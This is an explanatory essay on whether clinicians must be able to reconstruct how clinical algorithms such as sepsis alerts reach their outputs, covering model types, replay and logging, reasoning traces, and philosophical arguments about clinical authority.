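# Whether clinicians must be able to reconstruct how a clinical algorithm reached its output

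## Clinical algorithms, opacity and the clinician's authority

A clinical algorithm is software that turns data about a patient into a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation. It counts as clinical decision support when a clinician receives the output and makes the decision. Medicine has had simple tools of this kind for decades, including scores that a nurse can add up on paper. Many newer ones run calculations that no clinician can follow, and doctors, philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much that matters. Some hold that a doctor who cannot trace how the algorithm got from the patient's data to its output is no longer really in charge of the decision. Others think the algorithm needs only a good enough record of accuracy.

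In a hypothetical case, a doctor covering a surgical ward at night gets an alert that a patient has a 30% risk of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs and which can kill quickly. The patient had a bowel operation two days ago. When the doctor goes to see her, she has no fever, her blood pressure is normal, her wound looks clean, and she asks when she can go home. The doctor sees no sign of sepsis and has to decide whether to treat, test, wait or dismiss the alert.

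Mistakes in either direction can harm patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite earlier research linking each hour of delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality. But needless antibiotics can cause allergic reactions, gut infections and bacterial resistance, and a doctor who responds fully to every alert will have little time left for other patients.

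The 30% figure helps the doctor less than it seems to. If it is accurate, then out of 100 patients with this alert, 30 have sepsis or soon will, and 70 will never get it. So it is not very surprising that a patient with the alert looks well, and this does not show that the alert is wrong. The software may have picked up a slow drift in her pulse and blood counts that nobody on the ward has put together, or it may have mistaken the ordinary after-effects of surgery for an infection. The doctor would want to act differently in those two situations, but cannot tell them apart from the alert.

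Doctors responding to real alerts face a harder task. Probably the best-known alert system is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. According to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, with the alert threshold at each set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a figure of 14.5% at a threshold of 25, and roughly 24 false alerts for every true one when each prediction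 is counted separately. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

Still, Wong and colleagues found that in the patients the model correctly flagged, the alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. A clinician who can't see anything wrong with a patient therefore has a weaker reason to ignore the alert than it might seem.

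### What clinicians use now

Sepsis alerts are one of many kinds of risk score. Others estimate, for example, a patient's chance of being back in hospital within a month. ASTP (2025), the US government's office for health technology policy, found that 71% of American hospitals had predictive AI built into their record systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023.

Image reading is the second big use. Mesko's *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,600 AI-enabled devices by September 2026, more in radiology than in any other field. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) reports that imaging tools made up nearly 80% of the just over 1,300 devices listed at the turn of the year.

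Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in prose, are the newest clinical algorithms and have spread fastest. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research, published in JAMA in October 2026, on about 950,000 US clinicians who used one such tool, OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog post on the study, notes that three of its authors work for OpenEvidence and that it measured only use and did not assess whether the answers were right. The post also notes that clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. The share of such questions ranged from 35% in the lowest specialty to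 88% in emergency medicine, the highest. This matters for clinicians' authority because they are least able to check an answer from memory when it falls outside their own field.

The best recent numbers for doctors as a whole come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question, 72% used at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The 81% in the AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, includes another 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers.) Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reports that a later survey by Doximity, which runs an online network for doctors, found that more than half of physicians use AI daily.

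Much of doctors' use of AI is for reading and paperwork. In the AMA survey, the most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, and only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. These figures may understate how many doctors get advice from an algorithm, since a doctor who receives sepsis alerts from the hospital's record system might not think of that as using AI.

### How a model comes to have steps that nobody wrote

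The first version of the Epic model was a logistic regression, which is about as simple as a learned model gets. The model multiplies each fact about the patient (age, pulse, a blood count) by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n)}}$$

Here the $x$ values are the facts and the $b$ values are the weights. A total of −0.85, for instance, comes out as 30%. People choose which facts go in, and a computer sets the weights. It compares the model's predictions with what happened to past patients, using their records, and adjusts the weights until the errors are as small as it can make them. Anyone with the weights and a calculator can then work through a patient's score.

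The second version uses gradient-boosted trees. A tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pulse is above 100 and, if so, whether the platelet count is below 150. Each chain ends in a small number that moves the score up or down, and the score comes from the sum of these numbers across all the trees. The computer builds one tree, measures its errors, builds another to correct them, and repeats the process, often for hundreds of rounds. A person can read any single tree in a few seconds, but the patient's pulse may appear in dozens of them, with a different cut-off each time and combined with different facts, and nobody can hold all of that in mind at once.

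Dutta and colleagues describe how the work was divided when Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, set up this version. Epic fixed the type of model, the inputs and the training settings. The hospital group matched those inputs to its own records and ran the training on about 250,000 past encounters. The training procedure then produced the questions and the cut-offs. No one at Epic or the hospital wrote a rule about what a rising pulse means two days after bowel surgery, so an engineer who wanted to know how the model handles such a patient would have to investigate it as an outsider would.

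Hospitals that use the same product can be running different calculations. All four sites in the study by Wong and colleagues had tuned the model to their own patients, and the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If each site used that score as its alert threshold, a patient who scored 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta.

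Image-reading models and language models take this much further. They are neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of weighted sums. Training also sets these weights, which can number from millions to hundreds of billions.

### Complexity and secrecy

A model is opaque, or a black box, if a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output. This can happen for two different reasons, and people often confuse them when arguing about black boxes.

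One source of opacity is complexity. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, point out that even the most complex program can be described completely, down to every multiplication, but the full description is too long to mean anything to a human reader.

The other source of opacity is secrecy. The first Epic model was simple enough to follow by hand, but it was proprietary, so ward doctors could not follow it any more than they could follow a neural network. Conversely, a developer can publish every weight of a neural network and still no one will be able to understand it. The second Epic model is both complex and proprietary.

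The distinction matters because a law or a purchasing contract can quickly end secrecy but can do nothing about complexity. Secrecy also comes in degrees. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic makes the full details of how it developed the second version available to its customers. A hospital's data team may therefore know much more than the doctor at the bedside.

### Four parts of clinical authority

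Clinical authority is the standing to decide on a patient's care. It has four parts: the clinician makes the decision, has the power to overrule advice, can give reasons, and answers for the result. An opaque alert affects each part differently.

After an alert, the doctor still decides whether to start antibiotics. Blackman and Veerapen complain that many arguments against black boxes assume that using one means handing the decision over to it, and for decision support, that complaint seems fair. However, hospital rules can reduce this part of the doctor's authority whether or not the model is opaque. A protocol that required staff to give antibiotics within an hour of every alert would take the decision away from the doctor even if the model were a simple sum.

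Overruling the alert is less straightforward. The doctor can dismiss it with a click, but doing so well requires knowing something the model left out or got wrong. The doctor knows that the patient has just had surgery and looks well, but may not know whether the model's estimate already reflects the surgery. If it does, counting the surgery again as a reason for doubt is a mistake, but if it doesn't, the surgery may be an excellent reason to dismiss the alert. Without some idea of what went into the 30% figure, the doctor can only guess when to overrule it.

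Opacity is most obviously a problem when clinicians have to give reasons. If a doctor starts antibiotics because of an algorithm's risk score and the patient asks why, the doctor can answer, "The computer put your risk at 30%." That is a reason of sorts, and doctors cite laboratory results every day without being able to describe the chemistry inside the analyser. Much of the dispute is about whether citing the algorithm is like citing a laboratory result.

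The doctor must also answer for the result. If the doctor dismisses the alert and the patient then collapses, the doctor faces the family, the hospital's inquiry and possibly a court, though the law varies by country. Physicians are concerned about this. When the AMA asked them to rank seven regulatory measures that would increase their trust in AI, they ranked clear rules on liability first.

### Knowing the system and knowing the reason

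A doctor might ask for two kinds of information about the alert. Transparency about the system covers what data the model was trained on, which inputs it uses, and how often it has been right and in which patients. An explanation of one output covers why this patient got this score tonight. Blackman and Veerapen note that the usual example of an explanation is a heat map laid over a scan, colouring the regions that the software treated as important.

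The first Epic model helps show why transparency about a model may not explain a single output. It counted antibiotics among its predictors, which Wong and colleagues list as one possible cause of its poor performance. An antibiotic order usually means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so the alert partly reflected the staff's own suspicion. But surgeons also routinely give antibiotics around a bowel operation as a precaution. If the ward doctor's system worked in the same way, transparency would reveal that antibiotics raise scores in general, but the doctor would need an explanation of the single output to learn whether they had raised this score. If they had, the alarm might reflect only the precaution.

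Blackman and Veerapen think that transparency about a model addresses more of clinicians' concerns than people suppose. A clinician who worries that a model may not suit a particular patient can compare the patient with the people in the training data, without an explanation of the output. They add that a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer. This is a good reply for problems that affect whole groups of patients, but it helps less with individual patients. A doctor may know that the model works on surgical patients in general and still not know how it reached its output for a particular one.

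### The question and four answers to it

Scholars disagree about whether clinicians must be able to reconstruct how an algorithm reached its output in order to keep their authority over the decision. Some of the disagreement, though not all, arises because "reconstruct" can mean anything from rerunning the software to following every step of the arithmetic. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus and no movement towards one over time. Two philosophers had become the main representatives of the opposing positions. Luciano Floridi wants explicability to be a fifth principle of medical ethics, alongside autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice, while Alex John London puts accuracy first.

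There are four main views. The first is that opacity removes the doctor's authority, because a doctor who cannot examine the grounds for the 30% figure can only obey it or ignore it. The second, which philosophers call reliabilism, is that tested reliability is enough, and the doctor should trust the alert exactly as much as its record with similar patients warrants. The third is that clinicians need to know which facts about the patient drove the score, what would have changed it, and how well the model has done before, but not every step of the calculation. The fourth, whose best-known advocate is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, is that hospitals need not choose between accuracy and intelligibility, because a model simple enough to follow can often predict as well as an opaque one.

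## What it would take to reconstruct every step

People use "reconstruct" for four different things, and a hospital can have any one of them without the others. Suppose the ward doctor asks the hospital's data team how the software arrived at a 30% risk of sepsis. The team could do a replay, running the same version of the software on the same inputs to confirm that 30% comes out again. It could do a model inspection, following the calculation from the patient's data to the score. It could give the doctor case reasons, meaning which facts about this patient raised the score and what would have lowered it. Or it could send the model's provenance, which is the record of what data the developers built it on, how they tested it and how well it did.

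### A score that anyone can reconstruct

CURB-65, a score for pneumonia severity, shows all four at their easiest. A patient gets one point each for new confusion, a blood urea above 7 mmol/L, a breathing rate of 30 or more a minute, low blood pressure (below 90 systolic, or 60 or less diastolic), and an age of 65 or over. A 72-year-old woman with a urea of 9, a breathing rate of 24, a blood pressure of 118/70 and no confusion scores 2, with one point for her age and one for her urea. *CURB-65 for community-acquired pneumonia severity using severity index* classifies a score of 0 or 1 as low risk, 2 as moderate and 3 or more as high.

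The sum takes less than a minute, and anyone who does it has retraced every step, because the sum is the whole model. The reasons for this patient's result are just as easy to find. She would have scored as low risk with a urea of 7 and as high risk with a breathing rate of 30.

However, a doctor can add up a CURB-65 score without learning where its rules came from, why urea starts to count above 7 and not above 8, or that a useful predictor was left out. The researchers who built the score took their cut-offs from earlier pneumonia rules. They pooled data on 1,068 adults in Britain, New Zealand and the Netherlands, built the score on 80% of them and checked it on the rest. They also found that low albumin, a blood protein, helped to predict death, but they left it out because many hospitals could not get the test routinely, particularly at night.

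With more complicated models the four kinds come apart, because they need different records and suit different people.

| Kind | What someone must store | Who could use it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The exact software version and settings, the inputs as they stood at the time, and any random seed | A data team, the developer or an investigator with access to the software | Seconds of computing, once someone has the old version running |
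| Model inspection | Every rule or weight in the model | Anyone with a pencil, for a small score; for a large network, nobody | From under a minute to longer than a lifetime |
| Case reasons | The patient's inputs, plus either a readable model or a second method that estimates what drove the output | The clinician at the bedside, and the patient | About a minute to read |
| Provenance | A description of the training data, the test results and the version history | The committee that buys or approves the software; clinicians, in summary | Hours, but only once for each version |

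*Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025), a guide for teams that develop clinical AI, similarly distinguishes the reasons for one case from documentation of the whole system. It points out that the reasons for a case may have to include a trend. If a patient's consciousness score has been falling for six hours, the latest reading alone does not explain a high-risk prediction. The guide also quotes an intensive care clinician from earlier interviews who wanted to know "the equation" and its weights, so at least some clinicians do ask to inspect the model.

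### Which elements of a process matter

Much of the philosophical debate about opaque computing began with scientific simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The process is essentially opaque to the person if the person's nature makes it impossible to ever know them all.

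On this definition, opacity depends on who is asking and when. The sepsis model may be opaque to the ward doctor during a night shift and much less so to the data team the next morning. Writers on AI are often unclear about this. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that they use "opacity" sometimes for a property of the system and sometimes for the situation of the people trying to understand it.

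Whether a model is opaque under Humphreys's definition depends on which of its elements count as relevant. Humphreys thinks this varies with the kind of process, and gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs and another finds too trivial to mention. If every multiplication inside a sepsis model is relevant, the model is essentially opaque to every doctor, and neither training nor disclosure will help. If only the facts that drove the score and the model's record with similar patients are relevant, a hospital could remove the opacity by supplying them. The definition does not settle which of these is right for medicine. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long argued over the same point about scientific instruments, namely whether a user must know what happens inside one to know that its reading is accurate.

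*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), a computer science paper, divides transparency into three properties. One is simulatability, which a model has if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human capacity is so limited that the disagreement can only span a few orders of magnitude. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. A linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, although people usually call linear models interpretable.

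Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation has a plain meaning, as "one point for urea above 7" does. Lipton warns against relying on this too much. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, since vulnerable people may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill. Someone who read a positive weight by itself could conclude that the vaccine causes flu. So even a model that a doctor can follow line by line may not provide good reasons for its output in a particular case.

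Lipton's third property, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites Lipton for the term but applies it to models whose mathematical path from input to output is open to scrutiny, which is closer to model inspection.

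### Four billion multiplications

Image-reading networks fall far short of simulatability. ResNet-50, a popular image-recognition network, uses a design that Microsoft Research introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). It has 25.6 million parameters, according to *Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020). *ResRep* (2020) counts 4.09 billion multiply-adds for each image, using the same unit as the 2015 paper. A multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total.

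If a hospital trained a network of this size to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, a radiologist checking one result by hand would need about 130 years, working at one multiply-add a second without sleep. A thousand people working eight-hour days could finish in under five months, but they would confirm only that the computer had done the arithmetic correctly, which nobody doubted.

Recording the steps is much easier than checking them. A computer could store every product for one X-ray in about 16 gigabytes, at four bytes each. A line of this record might show that 0.37 times −0.012 is −0.00444, but none of the lines would refer to a lung or a shadow. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody would know how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it.

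Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing the general rule by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data involved. Creel argues that a person can have any of these without the others. Someone could know how a network's artificial neurons are connected and trace each one's response to a new image, but still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. That person would lack functional transparency.

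Creel also objects that Humphreys and Lipton use the wrong standard. Following one input through to one output shows little about the rest of the model, since the path might be an easy one, such as a case that leads straight to an error message. This is a serious objection for a committee that has to approve a model for thousands of patients. It also matters to a ward doctor with one patient, who wants to know what would have changed the score, because that depends on paths the calculation did not take. In a decision tree, following the branch for a platelet count of 160 does not show what would have happened at 140.

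These definitions fit some of the four kinds of reconstruction better than others. Replay depends on the information that Creel groups under run transparency, although the person running the replay need not understand any of it. Model inspection is more or less Lipton's simulatability, and for a larger program it requires Creel's structural transparency. Case reasons would follow from functional transparency plus the patient's data. When a model is too complex for that, people use what Lipton calls post-hoc explanations, which may be useful without showing how the model works.

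Provenance fits the definitions worst. Algorithmic transparency covers how training works, and Creel counts knowing how people collected the data as part of understanding a run. Creel's example is software that uses past arrests to predict reoffending and so inherits any bias in whom the police arrest. But none of the definitions includes how well a model did in tests on patients, which is the part of provenance that matters most to a reliabilist.

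### Why a replay can give a different answer

Replay is harder than it sounds. Suppose the ward patient does develop sepsis, and a month later the hospital's inquiry reruns the software and gets 22% instead of 30%. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes the same difficulty with trading software, where an auditor who gets a different answer cannot tell whether it comes from random sampling, a changed model version or a changed input.

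The version may have changed because the supplier updated the product or the hospital retuned it. The product's name and version number are not enough to identify the exact model, since each hospital may have tuned the product differently. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hospitals store a stable identifier for the exact model behind each output. For a model that keeps learning or has a memory, it would also allow a snapshot of the model's state.

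The patient's record will almost certainly have changed since the alert. Results from a blood sample taken before the alert may have arrived after it, and staff may have corrected a mistyped pulse. Rerunning the software on the current record would then use data it did not have when it raised the alert. To prevent this, a hospital has to keep the values the software used, or references that lead back to exactly those values, along with the time the software fetched them.

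Random sampling mainly affects language models. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picks one partly at random. If the operator stores the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, it can reproduce the same picks. The operator can also remove the randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the likeliest token. Even then, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out, the same question can get different answers.

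The remaining variation comes from rounding. A computer keeps only so many digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the computer adds each 4 separately and rounds each time, but to 1,010 if it adds the two 4s first. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a shared server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. A tiny difference in rounding can change which of two tokens the model chooses, and the text that follows may then differ. An answer about one patient can therefore depend on how many other people were using the system. *LLM-42* (2026) makes clear that the content of their requests has no effect.

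Engineers can fix this, but the fix slows the model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got identical output in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, by making the order of additions independent of the batch. This slowed the model by about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports cutting the average slowdown to about 34% and adding a seed for each request, so that an operator can repeat even a randomly sampled answer. *LLM-42* proposes enforcing exact repetition only for requests that need it, such as safety audits. In a hospital, the setting has to be on when the clinician first asks the question. If investigators switch it on a month later, they will get a repeatable answer, but it may not be the one the clinician saw.

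In practice, how much a model's answers vary depends on the question. Noori and colleagues logged a language model at UC San Diego Health that read patients' notes to report on the quality of sepsis care, and repeatedly asked it the same questions. On average, 95.4% of pairs of answers agreed, and the answer never changed for 83.6% of patient-question combinations. Agreement was 98.9% on whether a patient had refused treatment, which the notes usually state outright. It was lower on the questions where a clinician would most want a stable answer: 88.4% on whether the patient had severe sepsis and 86.4% on whether there was an infection.

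Replaying a case can be useful even if the hospital has kept the original output. It lets an investigator check that the output came from the software and data in the log and, more usefully, change one input at a time. For example, the data team could rerun the sepsis model without the antibiotics that the surgeons gave as a precaution, and see whether the score still reaches 30%. Replay can therefore provide case reasons for a model that nobody can inspect, as long as someone tries the right changes.

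Something similar is possible with scans. In *RVLM* (2026), a language model writes short programs that examine medical images, and the system logs every prompt, program and result. An expert can rerun a program on a different part of the image. According to the paper, a run can be replayed exactly from the same weights, inputs and program state, since the software that runs the programs is deterministic. But the programs also use a vision model to describe what is in the scan, so the replay is exact only if that model gives the same answers again.

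### What a hospital would have to log

Other industries have logged what their computers do for decades, but Noori and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for recording each use of AI in medicine. They propose MedLog, which would create a record every time a model runs. Each record identifies the model, the patient, and the person or program that called the model. It also holds the inputs, the outputs, any intermediate working, what happened to the patient afterwards, and any feedback from staff. A header gives the time and other technical details. The intermediate working is optional because storing all of it for every run would take a lot of space.

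The volume of records is still large. At the University Hospital of Bern, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care produced 223,840 records in 114 days from 212 patients, or more than a thousand per patient. The records are also sensitive because they cover clinicians' behaviour as well as patients' health. MedLog can store references to the data instead of copies, which protects privacy better, but replay then depends on another system keeping the originals.

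The Bern logs revealed a fault that reconstructing any single alert would not have found, because the arithmetic behind each score was correct. Among patients who went into circulatory failure within the next eight hours, Noori and colleagues found that the model's average risk estimate fell from 0.18 when the last laboratory result was under 2 hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. Doctors test the patients they are worried about, and the model had apparently learned to associate a lack of recent tests with lower risk. A clinician would naturally find a falling score reassuring. The developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found it to be minor, but their test left out the time points at which key measurements were missing.

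How a hospital organises its records matters as well as what it keeps. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with a language model auditing 44 runs of a system that develops financial strategies. The auditor could replay all 44 decisions when the stored files were arranged by stage of work and linked together. It could replay none when the same files were in no particular order, or when it had only the final outputs. The replays reran the checks on each strategy but took the original proposal, which a language model had generated, from the files. They therefore show that good records let an auditor verify what the system did with a proposal, but they did not test whether the model would make the same proposal again.

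It is easy to set a standard for logs that a system can meet without explaining anything. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) defines "decision reconstructability" for a decision $d$ as

$$DR(d) = \mathbf{1}[\text{action} \in \text{log}] \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{alternatives} \in \text{log}] \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{rationale} \in \text{log}]$$

Each term is 1 if the item is in the log and 0 if it is missing, so a decision counts as reconstructable only when all three are there. Requiring the log to include the alternatives is a good idea, and few clinical alerts would meet that requirement. But the rationale term is 1 whenever the log contains a rationale, even a false one.

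### Reasoning traces and records made at the time

The same problem affects reasoning traces, the text a language model writes as it works through a problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes these traces among the things developers of AI agents should log so that people can reconstruct decisions later. The traces are worth keeping, but they do not record the model's computation.

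To produce each token, a language model passes the text so far through its weights, then adds the chosen token to the text. The reasoning trace is made up of these tokens. A model with eight billion weights performs roughly eight billion multiplications per token, so a trace of 500 tokens takes about four trillion multiplications, which do not appear in it. The trace affects the answer, because the model uses it as input when calculating later tokens. But something in the patient's notes can also affect the answer without appearing in the trace, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

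When asked to explain its output, the model generates the explanation by the same process that generated the output. Crooked Timber's *on humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of llms* (2026) applies Humphreys's idea and argues that a model such as Claude Opus 4.8 has no insight into its own workings either. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* concludes that auditors should not treat an agent's stated rationale as a record of why it acted.

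Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, tries to close the gap by changing when the record is made. For decisions such as clinical triage or appeals against an insurer's refusal to pay, Seck argues, an explanation must be "a record of the reasoning as it occurred", and a summary that someone puts together afterwards will not do. Seck's system divides the work into nine types of step, such as retrieving evidence, checking it against rules and challenging a draft conclusion. It writes the result of each step into a ledger as it goes. When a language model chooses the next step, the system records the choice and the stated reason for it before that step runs. Each entry also gets a fingerprint:

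$$h_i = \text{SHA256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the content of the entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the fingerprint of the entry before it, and SHA256 is a standard function that turns any text into a short code. Because each fingerprint depends on the previous one, altering an old entry breaks the chain at that point.

This is better than an explanation that someone writes after a patient has been harmed, when the outcome is already known. Where a fixed rule determines the next step, the ledger contains the true reason, because the rule is the whole explanation. For example, a finished draft always goes on to be challenged. Most of the other entries are text from language models. For these, the ledger's chain of fingerprints proves what the model wrote and when, but not whether the stated reason was misleading.

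Whether this falls short of Seck's own standard depends on how strictly we define "reasoning". Lipton remarks that humans also lack all three kinds of transparency, and doctors' notes do not record what their neurons were doing. If a record of reasoning has to capture the underlying process, no clinician has ever written one. If it only has to set out the steps and the stated grounds in order, before anyone knows the outcome, then Seck's ledger and a good set of clinical notes both qualify.

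## The case that opaque algorithms take authority from clinicians

People who think opaque algorithms weaken doctors' authority give several reasons, which call for different remedies. For example, a doctor who cannot tell how seriously to take an alert has a different problem from a patient who wants to know why an algorithm ranked one treatment first. Following the whole calculation may not help either of them.

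### Answering for a decision

Doctors are expected to be able to give their reasons for a diagnosis. In *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, de Boer and Kudina (2022) state this expectation more strictly than most writers. They hold that a responsible doctor should be able to trace the steps that led to a diagnosis, or at least reconstruct them afterwards. A doctor who relies on an opaque algorithm cannot do this for some of those steps.

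Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, gives a more careful version of this argument. Holm treats an algorithm's output as one piece of evidence among many. The doctor has to judge its quality and relevance, combine it with everything else about the patient, and defend the conclusion. Anyone with that duty should have the means to fulfill it, and Holm thinks this supports requiring an explanation of an opaque model's output. Without one, the ward doctor at an inquiry into a dismissed sepsis alert could describe what the examination found but could not say whether the software had already taken it into account.

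Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, draws on a worry raised by Grote and Berens, two earlier critics of opaque algorithms, that doctors will tend to agree with software that has a good record. A doctor who disagrees with the software and turns out to be wrong may be accused of irresponsibly ignoring it. Following the algorithm can therefore protect the doctor from blame even when doing so is worse for the patient.

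One objection is that doctors already answer for decisions based on reasoning they can't retrace. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* lists radiologists, pathologists and laboratory scientists as intermediaries between the treating doctor and the diagnosis. An expert who recognises a lesion at a glance often can't say how. Bearman and Ajjawi, whom the paper discusses, conclude that trying to see inside the black box is a mistake and that people should learn to work with opacity. The paper disagrees in the case of diagnosis, partly because a doctor can question a radiologist and hold them to account, but can't do either with a model.

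That difference is real, but a radiologist can explain only part of how they reached a reading. They can point to the shadow on the scan, say how confident they are, and consider whether it might be an old scar. They can't report what their visual system did. The comparison therefore supports requiring reasons specific to the case and an honest statement of uncertainty, but not an account of every step.

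The argument from responsibility does show that a hospital treats doctors unfairly and puts patients at risk if it makes them answer for decisions but gives them no way to judge an algorithm's advice. But it proves less than de Boer and Kudina's wording suggests.

A doctor has to trace only their own steps: examining the patient, seeing the alert, checking that the developers had tested the model on surgical patients, and deciding to take blood cultures. The 30% figure is an input to that reasoning, but the arithmetic behind it is not part of the reasoning, just as the chemistry of a lactate test is not. The doctor needs a way to tell when to give the figure less weight than usual.

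These critics do not always require doctors to be able to reconstruct how a model reached its output. When a model is opaque to doctors but not to its developers, de Boer and Kudina want the developers to explain it and the doctors to learn enough to understand the explanation. When nobody can understand the model, they ask that doctors be able to assess its output critically. Holm accepts that a good test record may sometimes be enough to justify relying on a model, and asks for explanations mainly when doctor and patient decide together.

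### Disagreeing with software

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, start with a disagreement between two doctors who are equally qualified and have seen the same evidence. The doctor in charge should therefore become less confident and must justify any decision to set the second opinion aside. But the two can talk, and one may persuade the other or they may agree on a test that would settle the matter.

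Suppose the second opinion comes from an opaque model. Its output stays the same whatever reasons the doctor puts forward. The doctor can't ignore it, because its record is good and the point of asking was to check their own view. They can't refute it either, because it comes with no reasoning to check for mistakes. Whichever opinion the doctor follows, the disagreement is "not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side". Kempt and Nagel compare this to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a contrary diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They think we would not let the doctor simply adopt the dead colleague's view.

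Kempt and Nagel consider an objection from Braun and colleagues that the output is only further evidence. Nobody expects to argue with a blood test, for example. Kempt and Nagel answer that medicine treats a second opinion as the judgement of an equal, and that people propose to use AI in this role. Their answer is fair for software that produces its own diagnosis, the only kind they discuss, but a sepsis alert is much closer to a blood test.

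Doctors can weigh evidence without arguing with it. The standard method multiplies the odds before a test by a ratio that measures how informative the test is:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{alert} \mid \text{sepsis})}{P(\text{alert} \mid \text{no sepsis})}$$

Suppose a doctor examines a patient and estimates a 5% risk of sepsis, and the software raises an alert for 60% of patients with sepsis and 12% of those without. An alert then multiplies the odds of sepsis by 5, from 1:19 to 5:19, which is a risk of about 21%. That might well justify taking blood cultures in a patient who looks fine.

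The calculation works only if the 60% and the 12% hold among patients like this one. If the alert rests mainly on her surgery, which the doctor had already considered, it adds much less than the calculation suggests. The doctor could find this out from the reasons for the alert in her case, or from a more specific test record showing how often patients turned out to have sepsis when the software raised an alert and the doctor thought they were well.

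An opaque output therefore gives a doctor something to weigh, but a bare output with a single accuracy figure gives too little to weigh it well, so the argument still matters. Letting the doctor inspect the whole model would not restore the conversation that Kempt and Nagel find missing, which requires a partner who gives reasons and responds to them. Anyone can add up a CURB-65 score, but it doesn't respond to reasons either. Kempt and Nagel have similar doubts about tools that estimate which features mattered most to a model, since the doctor still has to interpret the results. Language models can revise an answer in response to an objection, which makes the contrast with a human partner less sharp than it was in 2021, although the reasons they state may not be what produced the answer.

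Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". If the software contradicts the doctor's diagnosis, the doctor must ask a second doctor. If it agrees, nobody needs to do anything more. They waive the limits on using AI where no doctor is available, since some care is better than none.

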